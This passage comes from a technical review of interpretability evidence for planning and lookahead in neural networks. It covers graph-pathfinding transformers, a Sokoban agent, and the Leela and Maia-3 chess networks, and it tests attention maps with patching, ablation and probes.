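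Attention was therefore diffuse in the last layers, where the network looked least far ahead, and sharply focused during the long chain of steps. It would have been wrong to interpret the diffuse maps as this network evaluating distant consequences. The same heads can take part in backward chaining on other trees, so their maps also depend on the input.

### Planning tokens and pause tokens

Researchers can also build a planning stage into a model and compare its attention with that of a similar model that lacks one. Yin, Ding and colleagues (2024) did this in *Semformer*, using versions of GPT-2 that had to write out the whole path through a star graph. Standard training fails on this task because the model sees the correct earlier nodes and learns to predict each node by following an edge from the previous one. This leaves it unable to choose the first node, so it guesses.

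Yin and colleagues inserted a few extra tokens between the graph and the answer. In one model, Semformer, a second network compressed the correct answer into a set of vectors, and the extra tokens, called planning tokens, had to predict these vectors. In the comparison model, the extra tokens, called pause tokens, did not have to predict the vectors and only gave the model more room to compute. The table shows the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large. Path length includes the source.

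| Branches | Nodes per path | Standard training | Pause tokens | Planning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 99.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 99.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

For graphs with five branches, Yin and colleagues averaged attention across all heads in each layer. In layer 28, the planning tokens attended to the path that led to the answer, and the answer tokens attended to the planning tokens. The pause tokens did not attend selectively to the correct path and received little attention from the answer tokens.

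The attention maps are consistent with Semformer storing a plan in the planning tokens and reading it when it answers. But training required these tokens to predict the answer, so we would expect them to contain information about the path regardless of the attention pattern. Yin and colleagues did not intervene on the attention. One could block attention from the answer to the planning tokens and check whether accuracy on the first node falls to chance.

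### Plans in a network without attention

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in a recurrent convolutional network that has no attention. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network keeps a vector for each of the 64 squares, exchanges information between neighbouring squares, and updates its vectors three times before every move.

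Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find the plans, they trained probes on the vector of a single square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

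The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time, which resembles a parallel search from both ends. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the predictions became more accurate with each internal update. In some examples, the agent first formed a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from such examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that it forms them.

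To test whether the agent uses the plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. They added the probes' vectors to the network's internal values, marking squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the appropriate direction. An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added vectors from untrained probes. The table shows success rates in per cent.

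| Layer | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The success of the random vectors varied widely, but the trained vectors did better in every comparison. In the paper's examples, the internal plan that the probe read from the agent also changed to the long route. Because the vectors describe future moves and altering them alters those moves, these results are much stronger evidence of planning than an attention map could provide.

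A network can therefore plan without any attention pattern. Attention still matters to planning in a transformer because it is the only way to move information between positions. But the pattern may not be recognizable, as in the network that solved two-branch graphs, and the plan itself is in the vectors. A researcher who finds no sign of planning in a transformer's attention maps still has to probe and alter its internal values before concluding that it does not plan.

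### From one task to general models

The transformers that Xu and colleagues and Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed were unusually easy to interpret because they had one head per layer, learned only one task, and received input in which nearly every token mattered to that task. A head in a general language model can have several unrelated functions, and much of its input is irrelevant to any particular plan. Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only trees whose edges were listed from the leaves to the root, although their preliminary observations suggested similar mechanisms for other orders. They say it is unclear whether large language models solve such tasks in the same way.

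Even within one task, a learned method may fail on problems larger than those it was trained on. Semformer trained on graphs with 20 branches of ten nodes was 99.9% accurate on new graphs of that size, but 60.2% accurate with 21 branches and 2.8% with 25. Sheshadri and colleagues warn of "big disanalogies" between such problems and realistic planning. In a star graph, the goal is given and each edge is certain, while a chess player must allow for an opponent, and a writer often has no fixed goal. Bush and colleagues likewise leave open whether an agent can learn to plan in every kind of environment.

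Separate evidence that general models plan comes from Hanna and Ameisen, who report that the ability to plan a later word increases with scale in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They identified internal representations of the planned word and did not rely on attention maps. We cannot infer from the small tasks how often a general model plans, but these tasks provide counterexamples to general rules about attention. For example, diffuse attention in the tree network's late layers served a check for dead ends, so a proposal that such attention indicates long-term evaluation has to account for this case.

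## Interventions on attention in a chess network

Researchers know the right continuation of a chess puzzle in advance, as they do the right path through a star graph, so they can check whether a network trained on ordinary chess represents that continuation and uses it to choose a move. Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela's network by changing its internal values at one square, or in one attention head, at a time.

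Each player's turn counts as one move. In the puzzle described at the start, the knight's move is first, the pawn's capture is second, and the rook's checkmate is third. A move's target square is the square the piece lands on, so the three targets are g6, g6 and h4.

### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides, which is at least three moves long. To find puzzles that are hard to solve by heuristics, they used a second, much weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters, compared with 109 million in Leela's. They applied three filters:

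1. The weak network gave none of the player's moves in the line a probability above 10%.
2. Leela's network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
3. The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious and there was only one line to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The follow-up *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reused these puzzles but gives somewhat stricter thresholds of 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply.

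Leela's network normally receives the last eight positions of a game. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work from the current board alone, so they could alter a board without inventing a matching history. The fine-tuned network played as well as the original.

### Altering one detail of the board

To get a second input for activation patching, the researchers generated a few hundred altered boards for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept an altered board only if Leela's network gave the winning move less than 10% probability while the weak network hardly changed its assessment of that move. They also dropped boards that had become much better for the player, because the original move's probability often fell on those boards only because an even stronger move was available. Of the remaining boards, they chose the one that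 changed the weak network's output the least. This method selects changes that simple heuristics should mostly miss but that should strongly affect a network that looks ahead.

In the example puzzle, the altered square was h6. After the pawn on h7 captures the knight, the rook on h4 attacks the black king on h8 along an open file. Any piece on h6 would block that attack, so White would have given up the knight for nothing. The knight move would still be legal and give check.

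### Patching one square at a time

The researchers replaced the vector at one square after one layer with the corresponding vector from the altered board, and measured how much the log odds of the winning move fell. With 64 squares and 15 layers, 960 replacements are possible per puzzle. If the network gives a move probability p, the move's log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A fall of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%.

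The square with the largest effect changed with depth:

| Layers | Where patching had the largest effect | Example puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The altered square | h6 |
| Middle | The third move's target | h4 |
| Late | The first move's target | g6 |

We would expect the effects in the first and last rows whether or not the network looks ahead, because the two inputs differ at the altered square and the network computes the knight move's final score partly from the vector at g6. The effect at h4 is more informative because that square is the same in both inputs and the final score does not depend on it directly.

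In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. As a strict comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle and averaged these maxima, which gave 0.55. A reduction of that size would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

By contrast, patching the target square of the opponent's reply had little effect in puzzles where that square differs from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter.

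### A single attention weight

The vector at h4 can influence the knight move only if attention carries its information to another square. To find which heads do this, the researchers patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. L12H12 had by far the largest average effect.

They then found that in this head's attention maps, the first move's target often gives a large weight to the third move's target. Such a weight would carry information from a later move to an earlier one. In the example, it is the weight that g6 gives to h4. This weight was the largest of the head's 4,096 in 29.8% of the puzzles. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, the figure would be about 0.02%.

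Jenner and colleagues tested whether the weight matters by setting it to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The depth also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target mattered most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target mattered most after layer 12.

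This is strong evidence that the network uses the connection, but only in some puzzles. In most puzzles, removing the weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5. The result also depends on where the opponent's reply lands. In 83% of the selected puzzles, it lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the other 17%, removing the 4,095 other weights did more damage than removing the single one. L12H12 may have a different function in those puzzles, where patching it had much less effect.

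### Heads that follow the movement of pieces

Jenner and colleagues also found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, whose attention maps resemble the legal moves of the piece they are named after. These heads are spread fairly evenly over the layers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* reports heads with similar attention maps.

Such heads could help the network compute what a piece would do after a future move. A rook head connects h4 with the other squares on its rank and file, even if no rook is on h4. If the vector at h4 encodes that a rook may arrive there, the head can pass that information to the squares the rook would then attack. The head's attention pattern would not have to change, because the information about the future move would be in the vectors.

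To test this, the researchers took the heads that match the piece making the third move and set to zero the attention weights from other squares to the move's target square, except the weight from the piece's starting square. In the example, this would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4 to any square except d4, where the rook stands. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4 but would have trouble representing the checkmate that follows. The example only illustrates the method, because the experiment used puzzles with more than three moves, in which the third move has further consequences.

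The ablation lowered the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Ablating heads for other pieces, or ablating for a random square, had little effect, so the drop was not just a general effect of removing weights. But this intervention is much broader than removing one weight in L12H12. It also removes information about the current position, such as whether h4 is empty, so it is less specific evidence of lookahead.

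### A probe for the third move

The third line of evidence is a probe modelled on L12H12. It receives the target square t of the first move and computes a score for every square y:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are the network's vectors at the two squares, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a learned constant. Apart from the constant and the scaling, this has the same form as an attention score, with U and V acting as the key and query matrices. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the third move's target square. A second probe then predicts the square where the piece making that move starts. In the example, the correct target is h4 and the correct starting square is d4.

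Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe found the third move's target in 92% of cases. When they trained it on a copy of the network with random parameters, it found the target in 15%. Most of the probe's accuracy must therefore come from what the network learned, rather than from the probe's own training. However, a random copy is a fairly easy comparison because it hasn't learned even simple facts about a position, such as which squares are well defended. Training the probe on the weak chess network would be a stricter comparison.

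The probe is evidence that the network contains information about future moves, and the patching results are evidence that it uses this information, so together they make a good case for lookahead. In the published version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues report that the results also hold for the part of the network that estimates who will win, which shares most of its layers with the part that chooses moves.

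### What this means for diffuse attention

Jenner and colleagues found the head L12H12 by patching, used its attention maps to form a hypothesis, and tested that hypothesis by removing a single attention weight. In the full set of puzzles, that weight mattered more than the rest of the head's attention combined. None of this evidence depends on how widely a head spreads its attention.

Attention entropy and an averaged attention map could not have identified this connection, because they don't show which two squares the head links on a given board.

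L12H12 follows an abstract rule that becomes clear only to someone who knows the winning line. A reader who sees only the current board may find the link between g6 and h4 arbitrary, and on the next board the head links two other squares. The piece-movement heads follow some of the simplest rules in the network, but they also seem to take part in lookahead. A head can therefore contribute to lookahead even if its attention map is easy to describe.

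### Longer lines and other kinds of puzzle

Cruz repeated these experiments on longer lines and sorted the puzzles by their target squares. The first target gets the number 1, and each new square gets the next number. The example puzzle, with targets g6, g6 and h4, belongs to set 112. Patching one head at a time gave quite different results for the four sets of three-move puzzles:

| Set | What happens | Heads that matter most |
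|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The player captures the piece with which the opponent replied | None stands out |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None stands out |

L12H12 is thus not a general lookahead head. In set 123, patching the third move's target still had a moderate effect, but patching any single head did not. Several heads may together produce this effect, in which case patching them one at a time would reveal little.

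For five-move puzzles, the effect of the fifth move's target again depended on the puzzle set. It was strong in 11223, where the opponent captures twice in a row and the player then moves to a new square, and almost absent in 11233. In 11223, the head L12H12 carried information from the fifth move's target directly to the first move's. L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, mattered more in other lines.

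Cruz also collected 2,200 seven-move puzzles. The seventh move is the player's fourth turn, and patching its target square had a small effect in most sets. A probe could predict this square slightly better from Leela's network than from a random one. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's lookahead.

The results for the opponent's moves show why it is necessary to test separately whether information is present in the network and whether the network uses it. In a set where all five target squares differ, a probe could read the squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, with high accuracy, but patching those squares showed no significant direct effect in any set.

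### Two possible futures

To test whether the network looks ahead along more than one line of play, Cruz looked for puzzles with two promising lines, A and B. The network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30% and predict how each line would continue with fairly high confidence. Cruz excluded lines ending in checkmate. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions.

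Patching the third move's target in line B often raised the log odds of the first move in line A, and patching the third move's target in line A often did the same for the first move in line B. The probabilities of all moves must sum to 1, so anything that lowers the network's score for B's first move raises the probability of A's, even if the network does not weigh one line against the other. If these were the only two moves, a fall of 0.3 in the log odds of one would mean a rise of 0.3 in the log odds of the other.

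The result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the network represents two futures at once, each supporting its own first move. L12H12 seemed to process the two lines separately, with little attention between them. The network may compare the lines only in the output, where the softmax turns the scores of all moves into probabilities. Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition, but it is much simpler than what a chess program does when it explores lines, evaluates the final positions and revises its choice.

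### When cutting a connection has little effect

Despite the success with L12H12, removing an important connection may change little. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a probable example in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network with 15 layers of 32 heads. Because one head can have several functions, they trained a replacement for each attention layer that splits its work into 16,384 features, of which 30 are active at each square. Each feature has its own attention weights but moves only a single number. The replacements are approximate, explaining more than 60% of the variance in the original outputs.

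In the position the paper examines most closely, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects the queen there. The network gave this checkmate a probability of only 28.75%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture.

The researchers found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information from d3 to h7 about the bishop. When they zeroed the weight that h7 gives to d3 in all three at once, the probability of the winning move fell to 23.35%, a drop of about 0.28 in log odds. This drop seems surprisingly small, since the move would not be checkmate without the bishop.

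Lin, Jin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that features in several layers have similar functions. The three features write very similar information, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random features. But redundancy among these three cannot explain why cutting all of them had so little effect. Other features may also carry information about the bishop, or later layers may compensate for the cut.

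A stronger intervention then subtracted each feature's contribution twice, and the probability fell to 0.7%. This shows that the network is very sensitive to the information. It does not measure how much the features normally contribute, because subtracting a contribution twice replaces it with its opposite instead of just removing it.

Small changes to this position could also affect the network's output. Removing one feature that marks White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate from 28.8% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that the pawn made White's position look secure and biased the network towards a more cautious move.

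A weak effect from an ablation is therefore poor evidence that a function is absent. This applies to the puzzle sets in which Cruz found no important head, and it would also apply to ablations of diffuse late heads. But redundancy shouldn't be used to defend every claim about planning. Someone who suspects that several heads share a function should be able to name them, remove them together and predict a larger effect.

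The main example is a checkmate in one move, so it involves no later move. But the researchers also traced a puzzle with the same moves as the example above, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook move to h4. Features for a rook attack were active at h4, and an attention feature in layer 14 carried information from h4 to g6. This is only one position, but the result agrees with the earlier findings, which came from a different network and a different method.

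### Lookahead or pattern recognition?

The interventions show that the network's choice of the knight move depends on information at h4, but not how the network produced that information. Sceptics argue that the network may recognize patterns that span several moves without working through the moves themselves. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the sceptical side.

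For example, a network could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to win when the black king is in the corner and cannot escape to g8, only the pawn on h7 can take the knight, and a rook can reach an unguarded square on the h-file. These are all facts about the current board. With more training, the network could learn exceptions, such as a black piece that can block the file on h6. It would then recognize the whole combination at once, much as an experienced player recognizes a familiar checkmate.

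This network could produce all the results described above. Its choice would depend on whether the rook can use h4, so patching that square would harm the choice. The network would have to move this information to g6, so removing the attention weight would also harm the choice. A probe could identify h4 because that square is part of the pattern. The altered boards would not separate the two explanations either, since a piece on h6 is part of the current position.

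The two accounts differ in how well the ability should generalize. A network that works through moves could put familiar steps together into a combination it has never seen, while one that relies on patterns would need to have encountered something similar in training.

The best existing evidence that the network did not learn each combination separately is that the same components serve many different combinations. L12H12 links the targets of the first and third moves wherever they are on the board, and in some longer puzzles it does the same for the fifth. The piece-movement heads that matter are the ones that match the piece making the third move. The information at h4 also seems to concern a later position, since a rook on h4 would not give check while the pawn is still on h7.

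However, the shared machinery is also specialized. L12H12 works mainly when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, and it matters more when checkmate is near. A general procedure for looking ahead should depend less on such details. Cruz says the results cannot settle whether the network is doing "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

Tests of playing strength do not settle it either. Lin, Jin and colleagues report how often BT4 solved checkmate puzzles without an external search:

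| White's moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

We would expect this decline from a network that can look only a few moves ahead. We would also expect it from a network that recognizes patterns, because longer combinations involve more conditions and any particular one is rarer in training.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested generalization more directly in another chess transformer, which has 270 million parameters. It consistently chose legal moves in positions very different from its training data, and it found good moves in unusual puzzles. In Chess960, a variant that randomizes the pieces' starting positions, it adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than programs that search explicitly. These results suggest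 that the network does more than recall memorized positions but generalizes less well than explicit search, although the tests do not show what happens inside the network.

A more decisive experiment would remove one type of combination from the training games and check whether the network still finds it. If the network does, researchers could test whether the usual heads carry information about its later moves.

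Part of the disagreement is about what counts as lookahead. A network can meet the definition used here even if it learned to look ahead from many similar examples. There is fairly strong evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in some positions, but much less evidence that it plays through a line position by position.

### What the choice of puzzles means for the claim

Jenner and colleagues claim lookahead only for positions that passed their filters. They discarded most of the original puzzles because a weaker network could solve them, so their experiments don't show whether Leela's network looks ahead in those puzzles too or relies on heuristics.

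The filters also favour sacrifices. The first two moves share a target in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The effects are generally stronger in these puzzles, so averages such as 1.88 probably overstate the importance of the third move's target in chess puzzles as a whole. Requiring the opponent's reply to be obvious gives researchers a single line to look for, but it also excludes many positions in which a player would have to compare several replies.

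Choosing altered boards that strongly affect Leela's network probably also makes the patching effects larger. This selection does not easily explain why the effect was concentrated on the third move's target square, because the researchers did not use the target squares to choose the boards.

The experiments used only puzzles that the network solves, because a correct move has one known continuation to look for, whereas a network that chooses a wrong move could be representing any of many incorrect lines. As a result, the experiments do not show how often the network looks ahead and still goes wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* partly fills this gap. It repeated the experiments on 8,648 puzzles that the network solves in a middle layer but ultimately gets wrong, and found lookahead in those too.

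Quiet positions pose a more basic problem for the method. A player who strengthens a pawn structure may benefit 20 moves later without planning a particular line. Researchers then have no third move whose target they could patch, so these experiments cannot directly test for the long-term strategy that Davis and Sukthankar suggested for late layers.

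## Whether late layers of chess networks evaluate the long term

Davis and Sukthankar suggested that late layers serve long-term strategy, based on a single chess model. Studies of three other chess networks have since looked more closely at different layers, examining the moves a network would choose at each layer, the effect of removing heads one at a time, and the strategic concepts that probes can find.

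### Playing strength by layer

The logit lens must be adapted for Leela's network. Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to keep the values in a stable range. Most language models rescale only the copy that enters an attention layer or a feed-forward network (the small network that works on each position separately), so the residual stream remains a plain sum. Leela's network rescales the residual stream itself after every step, so its vectors at layer 8 are not in the form that the output stage normally receives.

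*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first posted in 2025 and since revised, solves this by sending the vectors through all the remaining layers with the outputs of their heads and feed-forward networks set to zero, leaving only the rescaling. The output stage then converts the vectors at all 64 squares into a probability for each legal move. The method involves no training. A readout trained to match the network's final answer would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that the researchers wanted to study.

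Each layer's readout became a player that always makes the readout's top-ranked move, and these players competed in a tournament. The full network's layers are numbered 0 to 14.

| Readout after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 6 | 997 |
| Layer 8 | 1,030 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated d Elo points higher than an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. Layer 10 would score about 62% against layer 6, and the full network would score about 97% against layer 13. The last three layers add more than twice as many Elo points as the eleven layers between layer 0 and layer 11.

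The late layers also change how the network ranks candidate moves. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the ranking at intermediate layers had little relation to the final ranking until about layer 12. The entropy of the move probabilities stayed roughly constant, so the later layers were not just raising the probability of a move already ranked first. This agrees with Davis and Sukthankar's finding that the top-ranked move typically emerged late.

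However, a middle layer could contain the right move in a form that the output stage cannot yet read, so some of the jump in strength may come from later layers converting it into a readable form. One puzzle shows how hard these readouts can be to interpret. Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then checkmating with a rook on h6, much like White's knight sacrifice in the earlier example. The table shows the percentage probability of three moves.

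| Move | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g3 (correct) | 26.7 | 19.0 | 28.0 | 49.2 | 87.5 |
| Queen to g1, with check | 22.7 | 49.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Rook to h6 | 2.6 | 9.4 | 51.7 | 9.6 | 0.2 |

The paper describes the rook move at layer 12 as a positional idea that happens to lose here. But the rook move is also the third move of the winning line, and layer 12 is where Jenner and colleagues found information about the third move reaching the first move's target square. The readout may therefore be showing a move the network represents for later as if it were a candidate for the current move. The study did not test this.

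### Puzzles solved midway and then lost

The late layers find the answer in that puzzle, but in others they discard it. The researchers applied filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues and looked for puzzles in which the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the preceding correct moves had been played. They found 8,648 such "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves and that passed the same filters.

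In one of them, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (correct) | 45.7 | 59.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

Leela's network also estimates who will win. When shown the position after the capture, it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning, but after the retreat to c8, it gives Black a 98.9% chance of losing. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. Before any move, though, it gives the player only a 21.6% chance of winning on average in these puzzles, compared with 63.0% in the solved puzzles.

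The network can thus rate the position one move later as winning, yet not account for that position when selecting a move. This is some evidence against the idea that the late layers evaluate distant consequences. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

The network looks ahead in these puzzles too, although the measured effects are somewhat smaller than in solved ones. In the example, zeroing the L12H12 weight that links the targets of the first and third moves lowered the final probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this weight mattered more than the head's other 4,095 weights combined.

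Lookahead may not have found the solution in every case. In the example, the capture already ranked first after layer 0, too early for much lookahead. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles are captures, so a crude preference for captures would sometimes be right by luck.

To check how much the solutions depend on lookahead, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown lookahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. They then counted how often an ablation removed the move from first place:

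| Attention weights set to zero | Correct move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The link in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The same link in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| All other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |

The researchers treat these rates as lower bounds because the same information can reach the first move's target by other routes. Lookahead therefore contributes to many of the solutions the network later discards. In more than half of these puzzles, though, the correct move kept its place without either link, so a heuristic may have been enough to find it.

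### What displaces the solution

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, and the final feed-forward network then displaces it. That network has no attention weights, so attention maps cannot show the step that changes the answer in these puzzles.

The correct lines involve a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one, neither a check nor a capture, in 68.3%. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used an older version of the chess program Stockfish, which scores features such as king safety with rules written by people. For each layer they computed

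preference for a feature = Σ (probability of a move) × (change in the feature's score after that move)

Suppose one move raises the player's king safety by 20 points and another lowers it by 10. A layer that gives the moves probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has a preference of −1. If a later layer swaps the probabilities, its preference is 11.

Early and middle layers gave more weight to threats against the opponent and to an exposed enemy king, while later layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

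The researchers then steered the network against this shift. They calculated which change to the vectors at a layer would most affect the preference, averaged it over positions from ordinary games, and added a multiple of it while the network solved puzzles. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best. With that change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Its success rate in held-out tests rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random changes of the same size helped far less.

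This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that steering restores solutions found by lookahead. With the same change, the network solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Checks make up 76.9% of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles, so any push towards attacking play should produce many of them. The researchers point out that puzzles tend to reward forcing moves. They have not worked out how the network implements the preference, and they ran the causal tests on only one network, although several other Leela networks lose solutions in the same way.

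### Is safe play long-term strategy?

These results could support the view that late layers serve long-term strategy. A safe king often matters many moves later, and a good strategist might give up a quick attack for it. The late layers also make the network much stronger overall.

In the forgotten puzzles, however, the safe move is a mistake by the standard of the network's training. Leela's network learns to match the results of a search program that explores many lines of play. When the researchers ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13 was closer to the search result than the final output was. The researchers therefore think the network has learned a preference that usually works in ordinary games and applies it even in positions where it fails.

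The network may favour a safe king because similar kings tended to survive in its training games, without representing the attack that would otherwise follow. By the definitions used here, this is a heuristic, even if its benefits come 20 moves later. "Long-term strategy" can mean either a rule that pays off in the long run or a representation of distant events, and the evidence from Leela supports only the first for its late layers. Those layers also contain heads, such as L12H12, that contribute to lookahead over a few moves.

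### Skill and depth in Maia-3

If late layers evaluate the long term, a chess network might depend on them more when a position requires looking further ahead. Litman provides an indirect test using Maia-3, a chess transformer trained to imitate people. Maia-3 takes an Elo rating as an input and predicts how a player of that strength would move, so a researcher can raise the skill level without changing the network's weights. The version in the study has 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 heads each.

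Litman measures where the computation for a move takes place by its "causal center of mass". This is the average layer of the heads, weighted by how much ablating each one changes the move's raw score in either direction:

centre = Σ (layer × change) / Σ change

Suppose only three heads affect the score. At low skill, ablating the heads in layers 2, 5 and 7 changes the score by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 respectively, so the centre (the average layer, weighted by these changes) is (1.2 + 1.0 + 1.4) / 1.0 = 3.6. At high skill, ablating the layer-2 head still changes the score by 0.6, but ablating either of the other two changes it by 0.5, so the centre is (1.2 + 2.5 + 3.5) / 1.6 = 4.5. The centre is 0.9 layers deeper at high skill even though the layer-2 head has the same effect.

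Something similar happened in Maia-3. The main experiment used forks of the king and queen. Raising the rating from 700 to 2,500 moved the centre 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The effect of one head in layer 2 stayed roughly constant, while two deeper heads, L5H2 and L7H12, came to have four to eight times as much effect on knight forks. The centre stayed short of the end of the network. For rook forks, it moved from 3.13 to 3.63, close to the middle layer.

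Litman compares the shift with a finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But the depth of human planning is counted in moves, not in processing steps as in a network. We can compare puzzles of different lengths to see whether the two kinds of depth are related. The table shows how much further the centre moved for the solution than for the network's best other move in the same position.

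| Kind of solution | Extra shift (layers) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in one move | 0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Checkmate in two moves | 0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Checkmate in three moves | 0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Long solution without checkmate | 0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Sacrifice | 0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |

The intervals for the three kinds of checkmate overlap, and the shift doesn't grow with the number of moves. The knight fork, which wins the queen on the player's next move, has the largest shift. Litman also cites a study in which language models did not use deeper layers for harder mathematics problems.

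The table measures how the centre changes with skill, so two kinds of puzzle could have very different centres and still shift by the same amount. A direct test of whether longer lines need later layers would compare the centres themselves at a fixed skill level, in otherwise similar positions. The measure also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which made the decisive change in most of Leela's forgotten puzzles.

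The shift also occurred for quiet moves and for blunders that leave a piece undefended, which moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper as they became less likely, so it is not specific to good moves. Deeper heads may suppress blunders at high skill, but the measure cannot show this because it uses absolute changes, so a head that makes a move more likely counts the same as one that makes it less likely.

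L7H12 is particularly relevant because it is in the last layer and its attention is harder to explain than that of L5H2, which attends in the pattern of a knight's moves. In the position Litman shows, L7H12 does something similar "but more diffusely", which may reflect a more complicated computation. Together, the two heads account for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at a rating of 2,500. A diffuse head in a final layer can therefore have a large effect, but the effect here is on a short tactic.

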